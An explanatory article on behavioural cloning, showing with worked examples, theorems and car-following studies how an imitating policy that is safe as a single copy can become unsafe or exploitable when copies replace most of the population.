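# When AI systems that imitate safe human behaviour replace the people they learned from

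## Imitated behaviour and the people around it

Behavioural cloning means building an AI agent by copying recorded behaviour. Engineers log what a person did in many situations, fit a model that predicts the action from the situation, and let the model act in the person's place. Robots and driving software learn this way, and so do language models in the stage of training where they imitate written examples.

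An AI agent that imitates people often looks safe when it starts work among them, but some of that safety may come from the people. Human drivers brake when it cuts in, and people punish cheating that it would let pass. People also differ from one another, so they rarely all make the same mistake at once. As copies of the agent replace people, these protections weaken, and behaviour that was safe among people may stop being safe. This problem applies to any system that starts as a few agents among many people and could come to outnumber them.

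### How behavioural cloning works

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how to train a model to imitate behaviour by collecting demonstrations, choosing a model and a loss function that measures how far the model's actions are from the demonstrator's, and training the model to make that loss small. This is ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train programs to label photographs, with actions in place of labels. It produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent that runs such a policy is a clone, and the people (or other agents) it learned from are its original population. The usual score for a clone is its imitation error, the average difference between its action probabilities and the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator encounters.

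*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early case. In 1992 Sammut and three colleagues changed a flight simulator so that it logged the state of the aircraft whenever the pilot moved a control. Three people each flew the same plan thirty times, from take-off through two turns to landing, which gave about 90,000 recorded events. A decision-tree program then turned each pilot's log into rules. One take-off rule amounts to pulling the stick well back once the aircraft is moving, until the nose reaches a set angle, and then levelling off. The autopilot built from these rules flew very smoothly, because the pruning that kept the rules short also removed many of the pilots' slips and corrections.

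The rules linked situations to actions without representing a goal. Bain and Sammut report that a clone could fail entirely outside the range of the recorded flights. The underlying problem, which engineers now call covariate shift, is that a clone's own small errors carry it into situations the demonstrator never met, where it has no examples to follow. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is acting, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it meets.

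In driving, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts ALVINN, a small neural network that followed a lane, among the earliest studies, and says the principle has not changed since, though the scale has grown greatly. By 2024–2025, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), driving networks trained on data from large vehicle fleets had begun to outperform older designs with separate hand-built modules, and in June 2025 Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin using such a network. Most end-to-end systems still learn by imitating human driving logs, according to *DriveZero* (2026), but the system in that paper learned by trial and error in simulated traffic rebuilt from real logs. It scored 95.3 on a planning benchmark where the human driver scores 94.8.

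### One copy and many copies

The 1992 autopilot flew alone in a simulator. Its environment was a set of equations of motion, which stay the same whether one copy is flying or a thousand are flying in separate simulators. A car's environment includes other drivers, so it changes when copies of a driving system replace them.

Any change to one agent's policy changes the environment of the agents around it, so a policy that works well with one set of partners can become useless with another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite of tests based on this fact. The paper gives the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will stay a small minority among human drivers or become the majority.

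Let p be the share of clones, meaning the fraction of the interacting population that runs the cloned policy (traffic researchers call this the penetration rate). A lone-copy test puts one clone, or very few, among the original population, so p is close to 0. In full replacement, every agent is a clone, so p = 1. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) makes the same distinction for very large populations. It examines how well a single clone does while everyone else keeps the original policy, and separately what happens when the whole population adopts the clone's policy. The clone and its imitation error are identical in both cases, but a lone clone meets the kind of reactions that shaped its training data, while a clone in a fully replaced population meets only the reactions of other clones, which nobody has recorded.

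Leibo and colleagues tested full replacement under the name "universalization", in which every player runs a copy of one policy. In a simulated chemistry game, one learning method produced agents that did well with both their training partners and unfamiliar ones, but scored low when every player was a copy of the same agent, because some agents had specialised and relied on others to do a different part of the job. These agents had learned from rewards, so the result is not direct evidence about cloning, but a clone that copies one specialist's half of a shared task would have the same weakness.

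In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that software agents that are provably safe on their own can produce unsafe behaviour as a group. The proof establishes that such groups exist, but not how common they are. Still, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already recommends that organisations deploying agents test how they behave together, even if each has passed its own evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds, because these failures often take time to develop.

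### An illustration: merging into a short gap

Suppose that drivers on a busy motorway often merge into gaps so short that the car behind has to brake, and that the driver behind does brake 95% of the time. The other 5% of merges end in a near miss or a crash. Engineers record the merging drivers and train a clone on the recordings. The clone copies the merge perfectly, but it never brakes for a merging car, because nobody recorded the drivers behind.

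Assume that the car behind is a random draw from the traffic and that people go on driving as before. With probability 1 − p a person is behind, who fails to brake 5% of the time. With probability p a clone is behind, and it always fails. So

conflict rate = 0.05(1 − p) + p = 0.05 + 0.95p.

A lone clone merging among people has a conflict rate of 5%, the same as a human driver. The rate doubles when the clones' share of traffic, p, reaches 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. When clones are half the traffic, the rate is 52.5%, and when they replace everyone, every such merge is a conflict. If the clones had also copied people's braking, at the same 95%, the rate would be 5% whatever their share. The rise here therefore comes from the missing braking, not from cloning or a high share of clones in itself.

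A better test of a single copy would catch this particular fault. Evaluators need only have a person merge in front of the clone and check whether it brakes. They will miss the fault if they score only the manoeuvres the clone starts itself, which is an easy mistake to make when the clone is what they are testing.

The engineers might not notice the problem from the imitation error either. Suppose they did record some moments when another driver cut in, that these make up 1% of the data, and that the clone gets them completely wrong and everything else right. In those moments, its probabilities of braking and of not braking are each off by 0.95, a total difference of 1.9. Averaged over all the data, the difference is only 0.019 out of a maximum of 2, so the clone looks like a nearly perfect copy.

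Other faults rarely show up with one clone, because they arise in situations that involve several. For example, if four cars driven by clones reach a junction together and each waits for another to go first, none of them moves, whereas among human drivers somebody always goes.

Real merges also depend on both parties. In the merging experiment in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), 1% of encounters between two human drivers ended in a collision, compared with 3% of encounters between a human and an automated vehicle. The difference was not statistically significant, but drivers needed more time to work out what the automated vehicle was doing. Every encounter had a person in at least one of the cars, so the experiment is only evidence about low values of p.

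The formula also does not account for how people may change their driving as clones become common, or how developers may retrain the clone on traffic it has already altered.

### What "safe" can mean

The obvious meaning of "safe" for an imitator that drives is that it rarely crashes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) give a more general version in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. If a dangerous event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it should stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. They prove a bound of this kind for an imitator that hands the decision back to the demonstrator when it is unsure. The bound compares the two in the same environment, so it does not cover the case where imitators replace the other drivers too.

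Regulators usually step in because of crashes, but a fleet can also fail when its cars stop and block the road, for example to an ambulance. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Eleven months earlier, Waymo cars could not operate during a power blackout in San Francisco and traffic jammed, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* (2026).

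A population can also be free of crashes and jams and yet be easy to take advantage of. Picture a fleet that gives way to anyone who pushes in. Other drivers will learn to push in. Game theory has an exact measure for this. Write V(π′, π) for the total reward that one agent can expect if it follows policy π′ while everyone else follows π. The exploitability of π is then

max over π′ of V(π′, π) − V(π, π),

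the most that a single agent could gain by departing from what everyone else does. When it is zero, nobody gains by changing policy alone, and the population is at a Nash equilibrium. That is a statement about incentives and no promise of a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, and both would do better if neither did.

Copying does not reliably preserve an equilibrium. Lambrecht and Laurière show that, under mild conditions, a lone clone with a small imitation error earns a reward close to that of the original population, but the exploitability of a population made up entirely of clones is much more sensitive to the same error. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, construct games in which the copy is exact in every situation the demonstrators visited but is still highly exploitable. The recordings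 don't cover situations that nobody visited, and a cheating player can steer the game into one.

The last meaning concerns norms. In one of the Melting Pot games, the players harvest berries beside a river, and the berries grow poorly if the river gets too dirty. Each player earns more by harvesting while others clean. Suppose a clone learns from a player who only harvests. If it is the only newcomer in a group that cleans, it does well and does the others little harm. If clones take over the group, nobody cleans and the harvest collapses, even though each clone behaves just as it did before.

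The same agents can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's total reward. In two of the games, these agents did about as well among themselves as ordinary selfish agents did, but with unfamiliar partners their scores fell closer to those of random play. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. Such a population would pass a test at full replacement but fail one in a mixed population. Good results at p = 1 therefore transfer no better than good results near p = 0, and neither determines the results in between.

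### The kinds of evidence

Research on the question consists of theorems, simulations, trials on real roads, reports of fleet incidents, and laboratory experiments, most of which test only part of it. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, varied the share of automated trucks around 63 human drivers and found no link between that share and the rate of rear-end conflicts. The study recorded only 113 conflicts, and each involved a human participant, so it does not show how automated vehicles would fare with no people around them.

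## What imitation guarantees for one copy and for a whole population

Clones can replace an entire population without changing anything, provided that they are good enough copies. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that n agents act over H steps. At each step every agent picks an action at random, using the probabilities that its own policy gives after the history so far. The world then changes in a way that may depend on the history and on everyone's actions. Writing h for the history at each step, one complete course of events has the probability

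P(start) × product over all steps of [ π₁(a₁ | h) × … × πₙ(aₙ | h) × P(next situation | h, a₁, …, aₙ) ].

Suppose clones replace some or all of the agents, and each clone has the same action probabilities as the agent it replaces after every possible history. Every factor in the product then keeps its value, so the probability of each course of events stays the same. A crash or a jam is a set of such courses of events, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The crash rate is therefore the same whether none, half or all of the agents are clones.

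The argument needs all of the following:

- The copies are exact after every history, including rare ones that barely affect an average score.
- They copy reactions as well as actions. The merging clone of the previous section failed here, because it never braked for others.
- They copy the whole mix of actions and not only the commonest one.
- They draw their actions independently of one another, since the formula multiplies their probabilities.
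- The people who remain go on behaving as before.

### Copying the mix

Two cars meet at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Every second, each human driver waits with probability 0.6 and sets off with probability 0.4. Exactly one sets off with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the other lets it cross. Both set off with probability 0.16, in which case they brake and try again. A meeting therefore lasts about 2.1 seconds on average.

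Suppose engineers build a clone that always takes the most common recorded action, which is to wait. When it meets a person, it crosses after 2.5 seconds on average and never causes a false start, so in a test with only one copy it would appear slightly slow and safer than a human driver. But when two of these clones meet, both wait forever.

A clone with the right mix solves this only if the two cars draw their random numbers independently. If both cars run the same random number generator from the same starting value, they always make the same choice, so both wait 60% of the time, both set off 40% of the time, and neither ever crosses. Yet each car, taken alone, has an imitation error of zero. Real fleets share maps, updates and remote support, which can correlate their errors in a similar way.

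Strictly, the proof also requires a separate clone of each person. If half the drivers always wait and the other half always go, a single clone of the average driver will choose between waiting and going at random every second, with equal odds. This changes the outcome at the bridge, in this case for the better, because two such clones soon get across, while two drivers who always wait never would.

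### Copies that are nearly exact

Real clones imitate imperfectly, so let δ be the imitation error, on its scale from 0 to 2. We can pair each clone's random choice with its demonstrator's so that the two differ with probability δ/2 at each step. Over H steps and n clones, the probability that any clone ever acts differently from its demonstrator is then at most nHδ/2. Replacing the demonstrators with clones therefore changes the probability of any event by at most nHδ/2.

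If four cars at a junction make 20 decisions each and δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.04. For a hundred cars it is 1, which rules out nothing. In a group that large, some clone may well act differently than its demonstrator would have, and safety depends on whether the effects stay local or spread.

### One clone among the people it copied

With a single clone the limit is only Hδ/2, or 1% in the same example. Errors after the first departure are harder to bound, because covariate shift may keep the clone making mistakes until the end. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound is the field's classic result on this problem. As Cohen and colleagues restate it, a clone that errs with probability ε per action in the demonstrator's situations makes at most T²ε errors over T steps of acting on its own. The bound contains T² because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to errors on up to T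 steps.

The square matters for long tasks. A driver who makes one decision a second makes 600 in ten minutes. At ε = 0.0001, a program that only labelled recorded situations would make 0.06 mistakes on average. For a clone that acts, the bound is 600² × 0.0001 = 36.

Mistakes need not pile up like this in environments where the clone can recover from them. Ross and Bagnell also designed a training method that lowers the bound to Tε in such environments. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) express recoverability as a limit u on how much the demonstrator can lose from one wrong step, and give a car crash as an example of an unrecoverable mistake. In traffic, u depends partly on the other drivers. A clone that drifts out of its lane recovers more easily if the driver beside it makes room. If clones that do not make room replace those drivers, u rises and each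 clone's guarantee weakens, even though the clone itself has not changed.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues take a more cautious approach. Their imitator assigns a weight to each of several possible models of the demonstrator and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It then considers only the models whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

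Suppose one plausible model of a driver gives braking a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, so they give not braking 0.1 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, so it brakes with probability 0.6 and doesn't brake with probability 0.1. The remaining 0.3 reflects the models' disagreement, and is the probability that the imitator hands the decision to the driver.

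Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer, in the sense that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, even over an unlimited future. They also ran a small simulation of a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each client wants a particular random mix of features, such as a Michelin star or vegetarian dishes, and leaves once the evidence for a wrong mix reaches 100 to 1. An imitator that always made the most common choice would soon lose them. Over 32,768 time steps, the cautious imitator asked for help about 487 times, on average across 20 runs, and lost no client.

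According to their safety theorem, as the demonstrator's probability P of causing some event falls towards zero, the imitator's probability falls towards zero as well, but far more slowly. The bound has roughly the form

K / (log(K / 27P))³,

where K grows with the square of the running time and with the inverse cube of α.

The constants are enormous. With two possible actions, a starting weight of 0.1 on the true model, α = 0.001 and a single time step, K is about 5 × 10¹¹, and the bound drops below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability under about 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰. The theorem therefore shows that an imitator can in principle keep the demonstrator's unlikely events unlikely, but it could not be used to certify a car. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

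The theorem also assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, and that the environment responds to the action, not to who chose it. Cohen and colleagues call the second assumption fairness. It fails if people treat a car differently because they can see that no one is driving it.

The theorem treats other drivers as part of the environment, and they can react in any way as long as the rule governing their reactions stays the same. Once clones have replaced the other drivers, the theorem compares a clone among clones with a person among clones, but the safety record that made the clone attractive comes from people among people. In the merging example, a human driver who pulls into a short gap in front of a clone also ends up in a conflict every time. The theorem still holds because the clone is no worse than its demonstrator would be on the same road, even though replacing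 the other drivers has made that road dangerous.

One could try to preserve the guarantee by treating all the drivers as one demonstrator and all the clones as one imitator, so that the environment is only the road and the laws of motion, which stay fixed. But K also grows in proportion to the number of possible actions, and a hundred cars with two choices each have 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions. The joint imitator would also need all the replaced drivers to remain available.

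### Very large populations

Theorists model large populations with mean-field games, which describe the limit of a game as the number of players goes to infinity. One representative agent faces the distribution of the population over situations, such as the density of cars on each stretch of road. That distribution can affect the agent's rewards and movements, but the agent is too small to affect the distribution. A single clone faces the distribution that the original population produces, but when clones replace the whole population, they produce the distribution themselves.

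Three numbers measure how strongly individuals depend on the population. L_P is the most an agent's chances of moving to each new situation can change per unit change in the population's distribution. L_r is the corresponding limit for its reward. L_E measures how strongly the policies respond to the distribution. If L_P is zero, other people can still affect an agent's reward, for example by making a trip less pleasant, but they cannot change where a given action takes the agent.

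*On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (Ramponi, Kolev et al., 2023) points out that earlier work evaluated a clone in a population that stays at equilibrium, although in many applications the population may adopt the learned policy. It proposes measuring a clone by its exploitability when everyone uses it. When L_P = 0, this exploitability is at most H²(r_max + 2L_r)δ, where r_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. This bound is quadratic in the horizon H, like the result for a single imitator. When L_P is above zero, the paper's bound grows exponentially with H.

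The exponential comes from a short calculation. Let d be the gap between the distribution of a clone and that of the original population. For a lone clone, the gap after one more step is at most

d + δ,

so the gap grows in a straight line. In a population of clones, the misplaced agents also change where everyone else's actions lead, and the limit becomes

(1 + L_P)d + δ,

which grows like compound interest.

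Lambrecht and Laurière extended the analysis to policies that respond to the crowd. A lone clone's reward differs from the demonstrator's by at most

H² δ r_max,

and this holds even if the environment changes abruptly with the population. For full replacement, the exploitability is at most

δ [ r_max H² + 2 (1 + L_P + L_E)^H (L_r + r_max(L_E + 1)) / (L_P + L_E)² ].

With H = 20, δ = 0.001, r_max = 1 and L_r = L_E = 0, the bound for a single clone is 0.4. The bound for the population is about 1.7 if L_P = 0.1 and about 27 if L_P = 0.5. Total rewards in this game lie between −20 and 20, so no gain can exceed 40, and a bound of 27 rules out very little.

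The formula is also loose when the dependence on the crowd is weak. At L_P = 0.01 it gives 24.8, which is more than at 0.1, even though the problem is easier at 0.01. The result is too high because the published proof omits some subtracted terms to keep the formula short. With those terms restored, the limit falls smoothly to 0.4, the value for a lone clone, as L_P goes to zero.

| L_P | Lone clone: reward lost | All clones: exploitability, published bound | All clones: exploitability, dropped terms restored |
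|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 24.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 27.0 | 26.5 |

These bounds are upper limits, and Ramponi and colleagues say they cannot claim the bounds are tight, so a large value does not show that a population of clones will do badly.

### A population that fails where one clone does not

A small example shows that compound growth can occur. Suppose a car is either moving or stuck, and a stuck car stays stuck and loses 1 point per step. A careful driver gets stuck only behind others, with probability 0.5 times the share of cars already stuck, so L_P = 0.5. In the original population everyone is careful and nobody starts out stuck, so nobody ever gets stuck. The clone also drives carefully, except that at each step it gets stuck on its own with probability 0.0005, which gives an imitation error of δ = 0.001.

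After 20 steps, a lone clone among careful drivers has a 1% chance of being stuck. In a population of clones, 88% are stuck. If the clones depend less on one another, with L_P = 0.1, about 2.8% of the population is stuck.

The example also shows that exploitability is a poor measure of physical harm. With L_P = 0.5, the average clone in the full population loses 3.6 points over the 20 steps. A driver who switched to perfect driving would lose only about 0.07 points fewer, because the other cars would still block the way. The population is therefore almost at equilibrium by this measure, even though most of its cars are stuck in a jam that the drivers could prevent only by changing together.

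Ramponi and colleagues simulated a related two-state game, which they call the attractor. In it, too, the worse state has no exit, and the risk of falling into it depends on where the rest of the population is. Cloning did worse as L_P increased, in line with the theory.

They also compared two ways of matching distributions instead of individual choices. In one, engineers place the clone among the original population and adjust it until it visits the same situations and takes the same actions there equally often. The exploitability bound for full replacement is still exponential in H. In the other, they let a whole population of clones run and match its distribution to the original one. The bound is then polynomial:

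((2L_r + r_max)H + 3 L_P r_max H²) × (the remaining mismatch).

In the numerical example, a mismatch of 0.001 gives 0.14 when L_P = 0.1 and 0.62 when L_P = 0.5. This method also did better than the others in the simulations, and the horizon and L_P affected it much less.

The improvement comes with a stricter requirement, because a mismatch of 0.001 in a running population of clones is much harder to achieve than an error of 0.001 in single decisions. In the example of the stuck cars, the error in single decisions is 0.001, but the mismatch after 20 steps is about 1.76 out of a maximum of 2. Engineers who measured this mismatch would see the jam, but they would have to run the clones together in a simulator that moves cars realistically when many are stuck. A recording of human traffic contains no such episode to check the simulator against.

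### Clones that can see the crowd

People respond to how busy a place is, and a clone generally needs to see the crowd to copy this. If the population follows the same pattern every day, the clone can instead infer from the time of day how crowded each place will be. This fails if a shock such as bad weather moves everyone at once, because the same place at the same hour may then be full one day and empty the next.

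Lambrecht and Laurière compared clones that observe the population's distribution with clones that do not, in three simulated games with such shocks. In the simplest game, agents choose between two options and prefer the less crowded one. In another, holidaymakers spread along a beach with 20 positions and want to be near the bar, but the bar loses its appeal once more than 10% of them are there. The third has two night clubs and agents who like company, but the music stops in a club that gets too full. In each game, the demonstrators followed an approximate equilibrium the researchers had computed.

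The experiments covered 25 combinations of settings per game, with five runs each. Clones that could see the crowd did better throughout than clones that could not. The latter had learned the demonstrators' average action and took it whether the bar was full or empty. In the night-club game, the advantage of seeing the crowd was less clear for a lone clone's reward than for the exploitability of a whole population.

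The bounds alone would favour a policy that ignores the crowd, because one that responds to it has a larger L_E, which raises the worst case. If L_E goes from 0 to 0.1 in the earlier example with L_P = 0.1, the published bound rises from 1.7 to 2.5. The bound allows for clones overreacting to one another, but it takes the imitation error as given, and a clone that cannot see the crowd may have a much larger error. The experiments involved no people, so it is still unknown how much human drivers respond to density and how well a clone can learn this from recordings.

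### Exact copies that others can exploit

Exploitability can also come from sources other than small errors. Tang and colleagues study a navigation app that recommends routes to a group of drivers and learns from an earlier version of itself. They judge the new version by two standards. The value gap is the most that any driver loses, compared with the old version, if everyone follows the recommendations. The regret gap measures the change in the temptation to disobey. It is the most any driver could gain by ignoring the new version, minus the most any driver could have gained by ignoring the old one.

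Cloning limits the value gap even when every agent is a clone. If the joint policy has an average error of ε, the gap grows at most in proportion to εH², as it does for one agent. If the reward counts crashes, this limits the number of extra crashes, provided nobody departs from the learned policy. However, the joint policy's error grows with the size of the group, and Bergerault and colleagues bound it by the number of players times the worst individual error.

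The regret gap has no such limit. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learned policy visits exactly the same situations as the demonstrator and takes exactly the same actions there, yet the regret gap is still H − 2. The demonstrators always take the same road at the first junction. If one player takes the other road, the pair arrives in a situation that the recordings do not contain. The demonstrator would have responded in a way that left the deviating player with nothing to gain. The copy has to guess, and a wrong guess lets the deviating player collect a point in almost every remaining step. More recordings would not help, because the demonstrators never reach that situation.

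This game also shows that exploitability can be harmless. Its two players share every reward, so the deviation that produces the gap of H − 2 benefits both. Bergerault and colleagues describe a variant in which designers can choose the rewards so that the deviating player gains a great deal at the unvisited end of the game. The fleet that gives way to anyone who pushes in could arise this way if nobody ever pushed in on the recorded drivers.

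Matching only where agents go, not what they do there, is weaker still. In one three-state game that Bergerault and colleagues built, demonstrators and copies both spend a third of their time in each state, and every state appears in the data. Yet the demonstrators earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step, while the copies lose an average of 1 point, because the copies move between the states by different actions, which carry different rewards. For the same reason, simulated traffic can have a realistic density on every road and still contain unrealistic driving.

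### Conditions that restore the guarantee

Bergerault and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators visit every possible situation and the copy matches their actions everywhere, the copy is identical to the original policy and so keeps its equilibrium. For approximate copies, Tang and colleagues assume that every situation makes up at least a fraction β of the demonstrators' experience. The regret gap of ordinary cloning is then at most of the order of εuH/β, and they construct a game that reaches this bound. A small β makes the bound large. If the rarest situation makes up a millionth of the data, an error ε of 0.001 gives ε/β = 1,000. Tang and colleagues also describe a method that avoids the 1/β factor by giving more weight to recorded situations that a deviating agent would reach more often, but it still needs some recordings of each of these situations.

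Another method by Tang and colleagues makes up for missing recordings by simulating every deviation an agent might try and asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations that follow. The regret gap is then at most of order εuH, without any assumption about coverage. For a driving fleet, this would mean putting human drivers in a simulator among cars that cut in, block and bluff, and recording how the drivers respond. Tang and colleagues left practical versions of both methods to later work.

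Earlier bounds became infinite if a deviating player could reach even one unrecorded situation. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe situations by a list of features and prove that the bound can stay finite if a new situation's features overlap enough with those of recorded ones. A clone that has seen cars cut in from the left lane may then know what to do when one cuts in from a slip road.

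The features must be neither too coarse nor too fine. If they make all situations look alike, coverage is formally perfect, but the clone cannot represent sensible behaviour. If each situation has its own feature, what the clone learns in one situation does not carry over to others, and the original coverage problem returns. Viano and colleagues also built a neural network version that queries the expert during training, and it clearly outperformed cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4. In both games, the opponent tries to reach positions that are unfamiliar to the clone.

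A different condition concerns the game instead of the data. A strategy is dominant if it is a best choice whatever the others do. If every demonstrator plays a dominant strategy, Bergerault and colleagues bound the exploitability of n clones by

2nε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest individual imitation error and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With two players, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.95, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 20 steps, the bound is 1.6 out of a possible 40. With a hundred players it is 80 and rules out nothing.

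Traffic seldom has dominant strategies, since whether a driver should go or wait at a one-lane bridge depends on what the other driver does. Bergerault and colleagues therefore generalise the result by adding to 2nε a term c(ε) that limits how far a player's best response can shift when the others' policies change by ε. The bound stays useful if players need to adjust only slightly to small errors by others.

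Suppose that waiting 60% of the time is an equilibrium at the bridge, so that each driver does equally well by waiting or going. Always going is then also a best response, and it differs from the 60/40 mix by 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. So c(ε) is at least 1.2 even for a perfect copy, and the bound is many times the largest possible gain. The problem here is with the bound. If a clone waits 61% of the time instead of 60%, another driver can gain only slightly from the difference in any one meeting, because the expected gain changes in proportion to the error.

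No quick calculation can settle every such case. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing just the lowest exploitability compatible with a given mismatch is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, even when all the rules and rewards are known.

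## Car-following: when copies amplify a disturbance and when they damp it

When one car in a lane slows down, the cars behind it slow in turn, and the disturbance may grow or shrink from each car to the next. Traffic engineers have measured this for single automated cars, for lines of identical ones, and for human traffic with one automated car in it. Car-following therefore offers some of the best physical evidence on how the same behaviour can have different effects depending on the share of cars that behave that way.

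Engineers wrote most of the controllers in these tests by hand and trained others by trial and error in simulation; none is a clone. The tests are still relevant because the stability of a line of cars depends on how each car responds to the one in front, regardless of where that response came from.

### How a small slowdown grows

Most of the tests are of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds the speed the driver chooses and slows down to keep a gap to the car ahead. The target gap is usually a fixed time, so the distance shrinks at lower speeds.

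Suppose the leading car slows by 6 mph, or 2.7 metres per second, and the next car has a target time gap of 0.8 seconds. At the new speed its target gap is 2.2 metres shorter. But if it needs the equivalent of two seconds to respond, it closes up by 5.4 metres before its speed matches the leader's. It is now 3.2 metres too close and must drive slower than the leader for a while to restore the gap. The third car therefore meets a larger slowdown than the second did, and amplifies it again. Cars far enough back may stop, even with no accident or bottleneck. When traffic speeds up, the same delay makes cars accelerate too much and then brake again. The result is a stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam, which travels backwards along the road.

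A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the one behind. To define this exactly, engineers split the disturbance into regular swings of different frequencies, as a sound can be split into tones. The gain at each frequency is the size of the follower's swing divided by the size of the leader's, and the line is string stable if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency. If every car has a gain of g at some frequency, a swing at that frequency is gⁿ times its original size after n cars. A passenger would not notice a gain of 1.02, but after a hundred cars the swing would be about seven times as large.

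Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe an ACC car by the formula

acceleration = k₁(s − η − τv) + k₂(v_lead − v),

where s is the gap, v the car's speed, η the gap at standstill and τ the time gap. The k₁ term corrects the gap and the k₂ term matches the speed of the car ahead. For a swing of frequency ω, the square of the gain is then

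(k₂²ω² + k₁²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + ω²(k₂ + k₁τ)²].

Requiring this to be at most 1 for every ω, and cancelling terms, leaves a simple condition:

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2.

A longer time gap or a stronger response to the car ahead helps stabilise the line. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.5, the line becomes stable at a time gap of about 1.24 seconds. Gunter and colleagues simulated nine such cars behind a leader. The slowdown grew from car to car with a time gap of 0.75 seconds and shrank with a gap of 3.2 seconds.

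### Seven commercial models, all unstable

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove set speed patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph or slowing briefly by up to 20 mph, while the test car followed under adaptive cruise control at its shortest or longest gap setting. GPS receivers tracked both cars over more than 1,200 miles.

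The manufacturers' software is secret, so the researchers fitted the formula above to each car's recorded behaviour, with an added sensor delay of up to a second. All seven models were string unstable at both settings. Stability requires k₁τ² + 2k₂τ to be at least 2, but in the fourteen fitted versions it was only 0.30 to 0.89. The delay also makes stability harder to achieve, and this condition leaves it out.

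Because that verdict rests on fitted equations, the researchers also tested a real line of eight cars: a computer-controlled leader and seven identical sedans with ACC at the shortest gap. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one before, and the seventh fell below 25 mph, at which point its ACC switched off and the driver had to take over. A disturbance of 6 mph had grown to 25 mph over seven followers, so the average gain per car was

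(25/6)^(1/7) ≈ 1.23.

This is an average, because the gain depends on frequency and the slowdown changed shape as it passed back through the line of cars. In a simulation with the fitted equations, the last car slowed only to a little under 34 mph, so if anything the equations made these cars look more stable than they were.

With a gain of 1.23, a single ACC car in ordinary traffic turns a slowdown of 6 mph into one of 7.4 mph. Its driver would hardly notice, and crash records and passenger surveys would not reveal a problem. But a test of a single copy can find the fault if it measures the gain. In a line of identical cars, each car responds to the one ahead in the same way, so one follower's gain predicts what a long line will do. Few of the population effects in the earlier sections are so easy to predict from a single copy.

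Fixing the fault also has serious drawbacks. If the sedan from the eight-car test kept its fitted k₁ and k₂, it would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds rather than 0.8 to be stable, even ignoring the sensor delay. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), with cars 5 metres long, that would reduce the flow in a lane from about 2,700 cars an hour to 1,200. Alternatively, the sedan could keep the short gap and respond about three and a half times as strongly to differences in speed, which would make the ride jerky. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) attributes the instability of these systems to their slow responses, which result from manufacturers putting individual comfort and smooth driving first.

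### Lines that damp a disturbance before they amplify it

An unstable controller can amplify slow swings while damping faster ones. In the earlier study, Gunter and colleagues fitted the same equations to a 2015 luxury electric car. At the shortest gap setting, the car amplified swings that took longer than about 18 seconds, with a maximum gain of 1.15. At the longest setting, it amplified only swings longer than about 53 seconds, with a maximum gain of 1.05, and damped all faster ones.

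The researchers then simulated a long line of these cars behind a leader that repeated recorded braking manoeuvres. At the shortest setting the disturbance grew. At the longest setting, a line of 15 cars damped it, but in lines of more than about 30 cars it began to grow again.

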